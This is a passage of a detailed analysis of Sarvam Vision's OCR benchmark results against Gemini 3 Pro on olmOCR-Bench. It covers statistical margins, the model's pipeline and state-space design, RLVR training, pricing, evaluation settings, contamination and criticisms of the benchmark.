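Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for "clustered" standard errors, which account for related questions, such as tests on the same page. The error can also be estimated by resampling whole groups of related items, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with different wordings of the same question. For olmOCR-Bench, that would mean resampling pages instead of individual tests. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, cites clustered standard errors more than three times as large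 as the uncorrected ones.

Miller's formulas require the result of every test, so Sarvam's published totals are not enough to apply them, but the totals allow a rough upper estimate of the margins. If all the tests on a page pass or fail together and each page in a category has the same number of tests, the number of pages can replace the number of tests in the formula. The margins then grow to ±2.4 points for Sarvam Vision and ±2.5 for Gemini 3 Pro. The margin for their difference becomes ±3.5, which is still smaller than the lead of 4.2 points. Uneven numbers of tests per page would widen that margin somewhat, but real tests on a page don't all pass or fail together, which would narrow it.

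Running both models on the same pages also makes the comparison more precise. An unusually hard set of pages would probably lower both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes the shared part of the drop. Miller therefore recommends publishing the differences between models question by question. Wang (2025) also favours paired comparisons as the more powerful method in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. If the errors in the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the margin of ±1.4 would shrink to about ±1.0. The actual correlation depends on which tests each model passed, and Sarvam's table gives only totals.

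Comparing many models increases the risk of finding a gap by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends correcting for the number of comparisons as well as for pairing. Sarvam's table compares its model with eight others. A common, cautious correction would widen the ±1.4 to about ±1.9, still well below 4.2.

The overall lead is therefore probably too large to be due to chance in which pages the benchmark contains, although these margins don't account for a prompt or setting that held one model back. The evidence is much weaker outside the two decisive categories. On the other six categories, Sarvam Vision's average lead of 0.9 points has a margin of ±1.7 even if the tests are independent, so the two models could be equally good on those pages. Gemini 3 Pro's lead of 3.9 points on old mathematics has a margin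 of ±4.9 and could also be due to chance.

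## How does Sarvam Vision turn a page into text?

Sarvam Vision reads a page with a layout parser, a reading-order network and a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model. Sarvam AI named all three in its launch post but did not explain how they fit together. Judging from the company's software and product pages, the most likely arrangement is that the parser finds the blocks of text, tables and pictures, the network puts the blocks in order, and the model writes out what they contain.

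### From blocks to text

The invented hydrology page has two columns, a rainfall table, a formula and a page number. The layout parser would draw a box around each of these and label it. The reading-order network would put the left column before the right one. The vision-language model would then receive the blocks one at a time, as images cropped from the page, and write out their contents. Finally, ordinary software would join the pieces into an HTML or Markdown file, perhaps leaving out the page number.

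The best evidence that the model reads separate blocks comes from the code Sarvam gave developers for connecting to the original version of its service. The code's comments list different instructions for different kinds of content. Standard text extraction is the default for "all text blocks". Other instructions convert tables to HTML or Markdown, convert charts to tables of data, or caption pictures in English or the document's language. Sarvam would have little reason to list these separately if the model read the whole page in response to a single instruction.

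The output is also divided into blocks. According to Sarvam AI's *Document Intelligence Overview*, customers can request the text of each block along with a tag and the coordinates of a box. Sarvam AI's *Akshar* describes an editing platform built on the model, where a user can click on any block to see where it came from on the page.

An example in the launch post also fits this account. Given a page from an AI research paper with a bar chart and two printed tables, Sarvam Vision turned the chart into a Markdown table of estimated values, such as "~0.195" for the height of one bar. The printed tables came out in a different format, as would happen if the model received a different instruction for each block.

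None of this rules out other arrangements. The model might receive the whole page along with each block's coordinates. The reading-order network could also run last, which wouldn't change the text if the model processes each block separately.

Reading block by block keeps a small model from mixing up two columns when it receives only one of them. It also limits the damage if the model gets stuck repeating a line, because that spoils one block instead of the whole page. But a mistake by the layout parser is hard to repair. If the parser misses a footnote, the model never receives it, and if the parser cuts a table in half, the model may be unable to match the lower half to its headings.

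The separate reading-order network did not give Sarvam Vision a clear advantage over other specialized systems. In Sarvam's own results, the model scored 82.2% on multi-column pages, which test reading order. DeepSeek OCR v2 scored 83.6%, and the other four specialized systems scored between 82.1% and 82.9%.

### What "state-space" means

Sarvam calls its vision-language model a state-space model, which is unusual. Most language models use attention, a method that compares each new token with all the earlier ones. A state-space model instead keeps a running summary of what it has processed, called the state, and updates it with every token. In its simplest form, the calculation is

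hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

yₜ = C hₜ

Here xₜ is the input at step *t*, hₜ is the state after that step and yₜ is the output. A, B and C are tables of numbers (matrices) that the model learns in training. A determines how much of the old state carries over, B determines how the new input changes the state, and C determines how the model computes the output from the state.

Suppose the state is a single number, with A = 0.5, B = 1 and C = 1. If the inputs are 8, 0 and 4, the state goes from 8 to 4 and then to 6. The final 6 is the latest input, 4, plus 2 left over from the first. Inputs of 0, 4 and 4 would also have ended at 6, so the inputs can't be recovered from the final state alone. A real model's state contains many more numbers and loses much less, but its size is still fixed.

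This fixed size saves memory and computation on long inputs:

| | Attention | State-space model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory after *n* tokens | Grows in proportion to *n* | Constant |
| Work to process the next token | Grows in proportion to *n* | Constant |
| Total work for *n* tokens | Grows with *n*² | Grows in proportion to *n* |

Attention makes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons for *n* tokens, counting each token's comparison with itself. That is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 50 million for 10,000. Ten times as many tokens therefore require about a hundred times as many comparisons, whereas a state-space model needs only ten times as many updates.

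The saving is probably modest for a single page. The Allen Institute's system represents a page image with about 1,000 tokens, and a model that reads one block at a time would have even shorter inputs. Attention is also only part of the computation for each token. Constant memory may still help a company that processes many pages at once, because each page or block uses less of the chip's memory.

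The fixed state is a risk for document reading because transcription depends on exact details, such as whether a subscript is an *i* or a *j*. A model with attention can look back at the part of the image that contains the subscript, but a pure state-space model can use only what its state has kept. Designers can reduce this risk by letting A, B and C vary with the input, so that the model keeps some details and discards others, or by adding a few layers of attention.

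Sarvam has not said in its launch post or developer guide whether it does either of these things. It also hasn't given the size of the state, the resolution of the images or the design of the component that converts them into tokens. It calls the model "inference-efficient", meaning it takes little compute to run, but published no speed or memory measurements with that claim.

There is little reason to credit the state-space design for the 84.3% score. Its usual advantage is efficiency, which olmOCR-Bench doesn't measure, and Sarvam AI attributes its main advances to data selection and training methods.

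### How Sarvam trained it

Sarvam started with its own 3-billion-parameter base model and trained it further in three stages:

- Continued pretraining gave the model more general practice at predicting what comes next, this time on data for the new task.
- Supervised fine-tuning showed it examples of the desired output, which it learned to imitate.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) had the model produce its own answers, which a program checked. Training then made high-scoring answers more likely.

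The data paired images of documents with text in English and the 22 official Indian languages. It included scientific literature, financial documents, government bulletins, historical manuscripts, textbooks, magazines and newspapers. Some pages were real, and Sarvam generated others. The exact text of a generated page is already known, which is most useful in languages with few transcribed documents.

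Sarvam prepared different data for different tasks. For charts, it paired images with extracted values, descriptions and analyses. Its table data focused on table structure and the relationships between cells, which olmOCR-Bench's table tests also check.

Sarvam doesn't say in its launch post how many pages it trained the model on, how many were synthetic, or whether another company's model transcribed any of them. It also doesn't say there whether it removed olmOCR-Bench's pages from the training data, as the Allen Institute did for its own model.

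### RLVR in a documented case

Sarvam has not said what rewards it used, so the best guide to how RLVR can improve a document reader is the Allen Institute's olmOCR 2. Poznanski and colleagues published the model, its training data and its code.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on about 268,000 transcribed pages. Fine-tuning eventually stopped helping much with complex tables and with formulas inside sentences. The researchers then wanted to train the model directly on pass-or-fail tests like those in their benchmark, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). This required thousands more tests, and people had already spent hours checking the benchmark's tests by hand.

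The new tests were generated automatically, starting with difficult pages sampled from real PDFs, including mathematics papers from arXiv. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was given an image of each page, described its layout, wrote HTML to reproduce it, and then compared the result with the original and revised the HTML. This cost about $0.12 a page, or roughly $260 for the final set of 2,186 pages.

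A program could then read the correct answers from the HTML. It turned headers and footers into text-absent tests, picked random table cells to test, and used the formulas as references for formula tests. This produced 30,381 tests, or about 14 per page.

Claude's copying errors did little harm, because olmOCR 2 trained on an image of the new page instead of the original. If Claude misread a rainfall figure of 112 as 117, the new page showed 117 and the test checked for 117.

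For each page, the model wrote 28 transcriptions, and the reward for each was the share of the page's tests it passed. For example, a transcription that passed four of six tests got 0.67. Two smaller checks on format rewarded the model for ending its answer properly instead of running on, and for listing details such as the page's language at the top.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the transcriptions of a page with one another. In its standard form, it calculates

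advantage = (reward − average reward for the page) / standard deviation of those rewards.

If the average reward is 0.5, a transcription with a reward of 0.67 has a positive advantage, and training makes the model more likely to write something similar, while one with 0.33 has a negative advantage and becomes less likely. When all 28 transcriptions get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Rewarding the share of tests passed makes such ties less common than an all-or-nothing reward would.

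The researchers also penalized the model for moving too far from its fine-tuned version. They ran the training six times with different random starting points and averaged the resulting models.

The results below come from their 2025 report. The gains are calculated from its scores, and the final model's scores include the effect of averaging.

| Category | After fine-tuning | After RLVR and averaging | Gain |
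|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv mathematics | 70.8 | 83.0 | +12.2 |
| Tables | 77.9 | 84.9 | +7.0 |
| Long tiny text | 78.7 | 81.9 | +3.2 |
| Old mathematics scans | 79.3 | 82.3 | +3.0 |
| Headers and footers | 93.7 | 96.1 | +2.4 |
| Multi-column | 81.3 | 83.7 | +2.4 |
| Old scans | 45.6 | 47.7 | +2.1 |
| Base | 99.3 | 99.7 | +0.4 |
| Overall | 78.3 | 82.4 | +4.1 |

In their 2026 paper, Poznanski and colleagues report an overall gain of 5.3 points from RLVR, again mostly from formulas and tables. The paper lists the finished model at 82.3%, which would imply a starting score of about 77.0%. The two publications may have started from different fine-tuned models. They also differ on old mathematics, where the 2026 paper describes a strong benefit but the 2025 scores rose by only three points.

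Both found little improvement on old scans. Poznanski and colleagues take this to mean that the main difficulty with badly degraded text is recognising the letters. A model that can't make out a faded word will rarely write it correctly by chance, so RLVR has few good attempts to reinforce.

The large gain on arXiv papers may help explain Sarvam Vision's largest lead over Gemini 3 Pro. The formula tests used to train olmOCR 2 follow the benchmark's rules, so the training rewarded the forms of LaTeX that the benchmark accepts. If Sarvam used similar rewards, its model would have had the same advantage.

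But a high formula score doesn't show that Sarvam trained on such tests. Infinity-Parser, another 7-billion-parameter document reader, also went through RLVR, but its rewards were based on edit distance, paragraph count and structural consistency. It still scored 84.4% on arXiv papers and 82.5% overall, about the same as olmOCR 2.

Most of olmOCR's improvement came before it used RLVR. Its score rose from 68.2% for the first version in February 2025 to 78.5% by August. Much of that increase came from changes to how the researchers ran the model. For example, they had been giving it the image and the instructions in a different order from the one used in training. Correcting the order and making the prompts consistent raised the score from 72.8% to 75.8%. A general-purpose model's score could be just as sensitive to these details.

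### Access and price

Sarvam AI offers the model as an online service. A customer's software uploads a document, checks periodically whether the job has finished, and downloads the result. The company's *Document AI API overview* lists four operations: transcribing a document, extracting chosen fields such as an invoice number, splitting a bundle into separate documents, and classifying documents by type.

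The service was free in February 2026. Sarvam AI's *Understand every document, in every major Indian language* then gave the price as 1.5 rupees a page. Sarvam later cut this by two-thirds, to 0.5 rupees, about half a US cent. Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI slashes Vision API pricing by 67%* reported that the company attributed the cut to more efficient infrastructure, not competition. The company had redesigned parts of the system that runs the model after customers sent more documents than it expected. Sarvam AI's *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits* still lists 0.5 rupees for transcribing a page and 1 rupee for extracting fields from it. Sarvam also sells transcription through Amazon's cloud marketplace at the same price.

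The published limits on document length have varied. An earlier edition of Sarvam AI's developer guide limited each PDF to ten pages and 200 megabytes, so customers had to split longer documents before uploading them. It listed the ten-page cap as the model's known limitation. Comments in the code for the original service give a maximum of 500 pages. The current guide no longer mentions ten pages and sets a separate limit for each operation. Its table of request limits is based on 20 pages per transcription request.

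Neither the launch post nor the current guide offers the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it) or a technical report. Outside researchers can therefore test the complete service, but they can't run the vision-language model separately from its helper modules to measure how much each part contributes. Their results may also not match the February result exactly, because Sarvam has since introduced an upgraded model, Sarvam Vision 1.5.

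### Failures that Sarvam has shown

In its launch post, Sarvam acknowledged that the model "is not perfect" and gave two examples of its mistakes. In the first, the model rendered the name on a Kolkata shop's Bengali sign as "Doyamondilibrerii" and translated it as "Doyamond Library", which Sarvam labels an incorrect translation. In the second, Sarvam showed the model a photograph of a busy street and asked for a description in Santhali, one of the less widely used official languages, but the model answered in English. Sarvam said the model can be poor at following such uncommon requests.

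Both examples involve describing photographs, so they reveal little about how the model fails on documents. A more informative example is one that Sarvam presents as a success, an old letter to an American president from a couple seeking a government post. The transcription is mostly readable, but it contains "regarded of politics or local influence", where the writer almost certainly meant "regardless", and "prompted me you and myself", which makes no sense. It also turns the closing "Your Obt Servants" into a heading. These mistakes are consistent with the model's score on old scans, its lowest in any category.

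Sarvam AI built its Akshar platform partly to address such errors. Software agents look for probable mistakes in the transcription and suggest corrections, which a person can accept or reject. On the product page, Sarvam AI says that the best document models are 90–95% accurate and that Akshar is meant to close the remaining gap. The company also wrongly describes the 84.3% there as Sarvam Vision's accuracy on "Indian documents", but the score is from the English split of olmOCR-Bench.

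## Was Gemini 3 Pro tested on equal terms?

Outsiders can't tell, because Sarvam AI has published too little about how it ran Gemini 3 Pro. Its launch post doesn't state what instructions the model received, how large the page images were, or whether Sarvam AI processed the answers before scoring them. Such choices have changed other models' scores by more than the 4.2 points between Sarvam Vision and Gemini 3 Pro.

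### What Sarvam disclosed

Sarvam AI published the pages, the tests and the category scores. Its account of the evaluation covers the restriction to English documents but not how it ran the other companies' models, which leaves five things about the Gemini run unknown:

- Prompt: whether Sarvam told Gemini to leave out headers and footers, and how it asked for formulas.
- Image resolution: how many pixels each page image had.
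- Reasoning level: how much working Gemini did before it answered.
- Retries: whether Sarvam repeated requests that failed or returned unusable text.
- Clean-up: whether software tidied Gemini's output before the scoring program checked it.

Other developers have disclosed such settings in a few lines. *LightOnOCR* (2026), which presents a 1-billion-parameter document reader, reports a maximum image size of 1,540 pixels and three attempts per page, with no retries or rotation of crooked pages. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, was 0.2.

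The benchmark can give very repeatable results when the settings are known. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* lists the Allen Institute's olmOCR 2, whose code is public, at 82.3%, and the institute itself reports 82.4%. The two sets of results differ by at most 0.6 points in any category.

### How each setting could have affected Gemini

The prompt matters most for headers and footers, because the benchmark penalizes a model for including them. LightOnOCR is an extreme case. Its developers wanted a transcription of the whole page, so during reinforcement learning they reversed the text-absent tests to reward the model for including headers. The model scored 19.7% on headers and footers, and including that category lowers its average from 83.2% to about 75.3%.

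Gemini 3 Pro's 84.0% is far too high for a model that transcribed everything, so Sarvam probably told it to leave headers out. Nanonets reported 26.7% for the same model, which looks more like a run without that instruction.

Sarvam's instruction may still have been weak. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored only 75.6% on headers and footers in Sarvam's table, but Poznanski and colleagues at the Allen Institute measured 93.6% for the older GPT-4.1 on the full benchmark. Sarvam's removal of non-English pages can't explain the gap, because GPT-4.1 would have scored about 90.6% on Sarvam's split even if all its failures were on English pages. A less explicit prompt could plausibly explain GPT-5.2's low score.

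A better prompt might not have helped Gemini as much, though. In *IndicOCR*, the later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on headers and footers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.9%, slightly below Gemini 3 Pro's score in Sarvam's test. Google's models may be more likely to transcribe everything on the page.

The scoring program identifies formulas by the marks that separate them from ordinary text, such as dollar signs. If a model uses marks that the program doesn't recognise, or writes a short formula in ordinary characters, it fails the test even though a reader would see nothing wrong. A prompt can specify which marks to use, and software can convert them afterwards.

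A recognised formula can still fail because of how its LaTeX is written. Such failures made up about a third of OCRia-1's total on arXiv papers, and counting them as passes would raise its score there from 85.0% to 89.9%. If a third of each model's arXiv failures in Sarvam's table were of this kind, counting them as passes would add 1.2 points to Gemini 3 Pro's overall score and 0.6 to Sarvam Vision's, leaving Sarvam Vision ahead by about 3.5 points. Formatting could explain most of the arXiv gap only if it affected Gemini 3 Pro much more than Sarvam Vision.

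Image resolution probably did little to lower Gemini 3 Pro's score. The Allen Institute gives its own OCR model images 1,288 pixels long, and EvalScope uses 2,048. Blurred images would lower scores most on long tiny text, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.3% there, within two points of the best system in Sarvam's table.

Failed requests are another common problem with online models. *ParseBench-2* (2026), another document-parsing test, gave a score of zero to pages that failed because of time limits, usage limits or a lack of credit, which lowered at least one system's total. An empty page in olmOCR-Bench would fail every test except the text-absent ones. But Gemini 3 Pro's Base score of 99.8% means only two or three of the 1,258 pages came back empty, repetitive or in the wrong script. Retries would have made little difference, unless some answers stopped partway down the page, which the Base check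 wouldn't catch.

The effect of the reasoning level is harder to judge. *ParseBench-2* prints the level beside the names of several Google models, as in "Gemini 3 Flash (minimal)". More reasoning might help a model work out a complicated table, but copying a plain paragraph requires very little reasoning.

### How far settings have moved other scores

Gemini 2.0 Flash, another Google model, shows how uncertain a general-purpose model's score can be. It scored 57.8% in the Allen Institute's first results and 66.3% in the institute's 2026 paper. That 8.5-point rise is about twice Sarvam Vision's lead over Gemini 3 Pro. Its score on arXiv papers rose from at most 54.5% to 73.9%.

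Poznanski and colleagues don't explain the change. The institute may have changed its prompt or scoring program, or Google may have updated the model. The largest known change was in the category that contributed most to Sarvam Vision's lead.

In the 2026 paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 62.1% overall, lower than its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash. On long tiny text it scored 34.4%, compared with 80.3% for the older model. Google is unlikely to have released a new model that was so much worse at reading small print. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had a low Base score, so it more likely gave many answers that were empty or got stuck repeating the same text.

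The Allen Institute's own reader, olmOCR, has the best-documented history. The dates and changes below come from the release notes Poznanski and colleagues published with the software. The 68.2% and 78.5% figures are from their 2026 paper, and the June score is from *dots.ocr* (2025), a paper on a competing reader.

| Date in 2025 | Version | Main change | Reported score or gain |
|---|---|---|---|
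| 25 February | 0.1.58 | First public release | 68.2% |
| 17 March | 0.1.60 | Better choice of temperature | No figure |
| 19 May | 0.1.68 | Corrected errors in the prompts | +2 points, to 77.4% |
| 17 June | 0.1.75 | Different software for running the model | 75.5% |
| 24 July | 0.2.1 | New model that needed fewer retries | +3 points |
| 13 August | 0.3.0 | New model and better handling of rotated and blank pages | 78.5% |
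| 21 October | 0.4.0 | New model trained with reinforcement learning | About +4 points, to 82.4% |

Correcting the prompts in May raised the score by two points without any change to the model. The June release notes list only changes to the software around the model, yet *dots.ocr* reports a score 1.9 points lower than the one the institute announced in May. Adding text extracted from the PDF to the prompt also made a small difference, since the June version scored 74.7% without it.

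Some of the fixes had nothing to do with reading. The first version of olmOCR had to answer in JSON, a data format with strict rules about quotation marks, and the software had to retry about 40% of pages. Switching to YAML, a more forgiving format, reduced the retry rate to about 1%.

The researchers also changed how the software retries failed pages. It now first tries each page at a temperature of 0.1, which keeps the output predictable, and raises the temperature to as high as 0.8 if attempts keep failing. This added about 0.3 points and reduced the share of pages that failed every attempt to about 0.01%.

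Engineering changes like these produced much of the rise between February and August, and the rest presumably came from the new models released in July and August.

This history shows how much a team can gain from months of work on the software around one model, not that Sarvam ran Gemini badly. Sarvam had much more reason to do that work for Sarvam Vision than for Gemini.

### A sensitivity test

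A simple calculation shows how much the result depends on Gemini's arXiv score. Sarvam measured 70.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, whereas *IndicOCR* gives the later Gemini 3.1 Pro 90.5%. Replacing the lower score with the higher one adds 19.9 points to Gemini 3 Pro's row:

(641.2 − 70.6 + 90.5) / 8 = 661.1 / 8 = 82.6.

The lead falls from 4.2 points to 1.7, only slightly more than the ±1.4 margin calculated earlier. That calculation relied on the generous assumption that all the tests are independent, so chance could explain a lead of this size.

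The table below makes other substitutions of the same kind in Gemini 3 Pro's row and leaves Sarvam Vision's score at 84.3%.

| Substituted score | Source | Gemini 3 Pro's mean | Sarvam Vision's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sarvam AI | 80.2 | 4.2 |
| Headers and footers, 95.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol in *IndicOCR* | 81.6 | 2.8 |
| arXiv, 87.1 | Gemini 3 Pro in Nanonets's test | 82.2 | 2.1 |
| arXiv, 90.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro in *IndicOCR* | 82.6 | 1.7 |
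| arXiv, 90.5, and headers and footers, 95.4 | Both *IndicOCR* scores | 84.1 | 0.3 |

Sarvam Vision stays ahead throughout, even though the method favours Gemini by using high scores from other tests for it and leaving Sarvam Vision's scores unchanged. The last row favours Gemini especially strongly, since no test has shown a Gemini model scoring 95.4% on headers and footers.

These substitutions don't show whether the 90.5% score came from a better model, better settings, or both. Gemini 3.1 Pro is newer, and Google may have improved how it reads or writes formulas. Bodhan AI may also have used a better prompt, but *IndicOCR* gives no settings for the Gemini run.

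The entire difference between Gemini 3 Pro's total in Sarvam's table and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in *IndicOCR* comes from arXiv papers. The other seven category scores add up to 570.6 for both models, though individual scores differ slightly. On old textbooks, which also test formulas, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.3%, slightly below Gemini 3 Pro's 84.9%. A general improvement in reading should have raised scores in more than one category, so the change was probably in how the model wrote formulas. Either Google's training or Bodhan AI's prompt could have caused it.

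Running both Gemini models with the same prompt would show why their scores differ. If Gemini 3 Pro also scored about 90% on the papers, that would mean Sarvam's settings had lowered its score. If it stayed near 70%, that would mean the newer model is better.

### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

No independent group appears to have run both Sarvam Vision and Gemini 3 Pro on the English split. Sarvam reported a total of 80.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. Nanonets reported two lower totals for it on the full benchmark, 67.7% and 77.7%, which don't suggest that Sarvam's figure was unusually low.

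*IndicOCR* lists Sarvam Vision at 84.3%, but this probably isn't independent confirmation of Sarvam's result. All eight category scores match Sarvam's to the decimal. Even the two runs of olmOCR 2 differed slightly in most categories, so Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat almost certainly copied Sarvam's figures. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar also helped found AI4Bharat, so it isn't a complete outsider.

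Retesting Sarvam Vision on the 1,258 pages would cost about 630 rupees, or roughly $6, at 0.5 rupees a page, but the test would now use the upgraded model.

### The case for and against the comparison

Several things count in Sarvam's favour. Another organisation wrote the tests, and a program scores the answers, so Sarvam's staff didn't have to judge whose transcription was better. Sarvam released its English split, so anyone can test another model on the same pages. It also published results in which other models beat its own, including Gemini 3 Pro's higher score on old textbooks and DeepSeek's on multi-column pages.

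But Sarvam was selling one of the products it compared. It could run Sarvam Vision many times during development and fix whatever went wrong, while Google had no part in choosing the settings for Gemini. The Allen Institute has the same conflict of interest when it compares olmOCR with its competitors. Poznanski and colleagues reduced it by printing the score a competing system's developers had reported whenever their own run of that system scored lower.

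Sarvam's scores for Chandra and PaddleOCR-VL are lower than the scores their developers reported on the full benchmark. The developers' scores cover a different set of pages, so Sarvam couldn't have substituted them for its own, but it could have reported both sets or asked the developers for their settings.

The other objection is that Sarvam compared a specialized pipeline with a general-purpose model. *GLM-OCR Technical Report* (2026), which describes another specialized document reader, also gives scores for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, but marks them "for reference only" and leaves them out of its ranking.

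The comparison is still useful to a company that wants to digitise documents, because the company can buy either service and doesn't need to care whether the accuracy comes from the model or the software around it. The objection matters more to anyone who takes the result as evidence that Sarvam built a better model than Google, because Google's model might also do better if a layout parser removed headers before the model read the page.

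### Could the models have trained on the test pages?

A model can score well on a public test because it saw the answers during training, a problem called contamination. The Allen Institute released olmOCR-Bench in May 2025, more than eight months before Sarvam launched its model. The release includes the tests as well as the pages, so anyone could see the correct formulas and passages.

The Allen Institute kept the benchmark's pages out of olmOCR's training data. Sarvam doesn't describe checking its own training data for them, either in its launch post or on the card for *olmOCR-bench (English Only)*.

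Training data can include a benchmark's documents even if the developers never cheated or downloaded the benchmark. The arXiv papers, Library of Congress letters and Internet Archive books were already online, and Sarvam's training data included scientific literature, historical manuscripts and textbooks. A team that collected arXiv papers with their LaTeX source could easily include some of the 521 in the English split. The same could have happened with Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released six months after the benchmark.

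Sarvam Vision passed only 49.8% of the tests on old scans, even though the letters in that category have public transcriptions. This is some evidence against wholesale memorisation. Its score on arXiv papers is harder to interpret, because a high score could reflect good training on formulas, exposure to some of the same papers, or both.

Results on newer tests also give some reason for caution about specialized models. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces a benchmark called PureDocBench. In one set of its results, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 72.0 and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scores 54.2, a gap of almost 18 points, compared with about four on the English subset of olmOCR-Bench in *IndicOCR*. PaddleOCR-VL's developers may have tuned it to the kinds of pages in older benchmarks, or PureDocBench may contain harder pages that favour larger models. Neither explanation requires contamination,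 and Sarvam Vision could behave differently.

The best check would be to test both models on new pages of the same kinds. Mathematics papers posted on arXiv after February 2026 can't have been in the original model's training data, and their source files would supply the correct formulas. If Sarvam Vision kept its advantage over Gemini 3 Pro on those papers, contamination would be a poor explanation for it.

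### Criticisms of olmOCR-Bench

Even a fair run of both models would only show how well they do on this benchmark's pages and tests. LlamaIndex objects that the pages include too few invoices, forms, financial statements and visual presentations to represent what people need to read. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* adds that the benchmark has no tests of charts or text formatting.

LlamaIndex supports its objection by saying that about 56% of the benchmark's documents are academic. That figure matches olmOCR's training data, not the benchmark. Poznanski and colleagues describe the training data as 55.9% academic. LlamaIndex also seems to confuse the two when it says that the institute excluded forms and foreign languages, since those filters applied to the training data. The objection is still sound, because mathematics papers and textbooks make up 44% of the PDFs in Sarvam's English split and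 none of the eight categories is for business documents.

The institute chose these pages to improve its own OCR model, so the benchmark isn't necessarily a good guide to how well either service reads invoices. A company would learn more by testing both services on a few dozen of its own invoices.

A second criticism, from LlamaIndex, is that the tests are brittle because an extra space, a missing comma or a different hyphen can make a correct transcription fail. This is partly wrong. The scoring program ignores differences in spacing, and each text test can allow a set number of wrong characters, but this tolerance doesn't cover every harmless difference.

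*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for French PDF-to-Markdown Conversion* (2026) includes an audit of failed olmOCR-Bench tests. It attributes at least three failures on long tiny text to incorrect benchmark annotations, although people had verified the tests. It classifies others as ambiguous, including one that depended on a dash at the end of a line. On old scans, it attributes most of the listed failures to the model's errors, such as wrong words and missing paragraphs.

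Such mistakes are too few to explain Sarvam Vision's lead. One test on long tiny text is worth about 0.03 points of the overall score, so even 20 incorrect tests would account for less than 0.6 points. Many of them would also lower both models' scores.

LlamaIndex also complains that the tests are too coarse, because a system can drop whole paragraphs and still pass if it keeps the tested phrase. *Falcon Perception* similarly calls the benchmark a strict test of factual correctness that doesn't measure the quality of the full output. A score based on the whole page would catch more omissions. Poznanski and colleagues reply that partial credit is useful only when it matches the quality of the output. They acknowledge progress on better measures for formulas but say that a well-calibrated score for many kinds of document "remains difficult".

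The Allen Institute also used the benchmark to develop its own reader, olmOCR. Poznanski and colleagues say they treated it as a "development suite" and consider this a strength, because developers can see from a failed test exactly what to fix. But it makes olmOCR's score a less reliable guide to how well the reader handles unfamiliar documents.

The same would be true of Sarvam Vision if Sarvam used the benchmark to choose between versions of its model. Suppose a company tests ten versions of about equal quality and publishes the highest score. Some of that score will be luck, even if no test page was in the training data. Sarvam hasn't said how often it ran the benchmark before launch or whether the results influenced the model.

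## How does Sarvam Vision compare with other models on English documents?

Sarvam Vision had the highest score of the nine systems in Sarvam's February table, but newer document readers have passed it. Datalab's Chandra OCR 2 scored 1.6 points higher on an English subset of olmOCR-Bench. On OmniDocBench, another test of document parsing, Sarvam Vision came seventh of nine in a comparison by Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat, about a point behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

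### The February ranking

The totals below are the means of the eight category scores that Sarvam AI published at launch.

| System | Type | Mean score | Points behind Sarvam Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Vision | Specialized | 84.3 | |
| Chandra | Specialized | 82.0 | 2.4 |
| Mistral OCR 3 | Specialized | 81.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General-purpose | 80.2 | 4.2 |
| PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 | Specialized | 79.3 | 5.1 |
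| PaddleOCR-VL | Specialized | 79.2 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek OCR v2 | Specialized | 78.8 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General-purpose | 77.5 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | General-purpose | 69.8 | 14.6 |

Sarvam Vision led in only three categories, by 1.1 points on arXiv papers, 0.6 on old scans and 0.1 on tables. It came first overall because it was never more than 4.8 points behind the leader in any category. Its largest deficit was on old mathematics, where Gemini 3 Flash had the best score, Chandra trailed it by 12.2 points and Mistral OCR 3 by 17.5.

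Those old textbooks make up only 36 of the 1,258 pages but account for 1.6 of the 2.7 points by which Sarvam Vision leads Mistral OCR 3. Without that category, Sarvam Vision would lead Mistral OCR 3 by 1.2 points and Chandra by 1.6. Its first place among specialized systems is therefore less secure than its lead over Gemini 3 Pro.

The two versions of PaddleOCR-VL have identical scores in four of the table's eight categories, including 85.4% on the 2,917 arXiv tests. Two different models would rarely match that closely, so Sarvam may have run the same version twice for some categories. Such an error wouldn't affect the comparison with Gemini 3 Pro.

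### Small models had already beaten large ones

Small specialized models were already beating large general-purpose ones on this benchmark when Sarvam launched its model. In the full-benchmark results from Poznanski and colleagues at the Allen Institute, the best general-purpose model is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, at 71.0%, and eleven specialized entries score higher. One of them, PaddleOCR-VL, scores 80.0% with only 0.9 billion parameters.

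However, the first release of olmOCR (68.2%) and Nanonets's 3-billion-parameter OCR2 (69.5%) both scored below GPT-4.1, even though they are specialized models.

The clearest evidence that specialized training helps comes from two models of the same size. Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL scores 64.5%, and olmOCR 2, which the Allen Institute built from it, scores 82.3%. Improvements to the surrounding software account for part of the 17.8-point difference.

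Gemini 3 Pro did well for a general-purpose model. In Sarvam's table, it beat three of the six specialized systems and finished 4.2 points behind the best of them. GPT-4.1 had been 11.3 points behind olmOCR 2. The two gaps come from different sets of pages, but they suggest general-purpose models were catching up.

### The ranking later in 2026

*IndicOCR* has a newer table for an "english subset" of olmOCR-Bench. It probably uses the same pages as Sarvam's split, since it includes Sarvam's February scores unchanged.

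| System | Overall | arXiv mathematics | Headers and footers | Old mathematics scans | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
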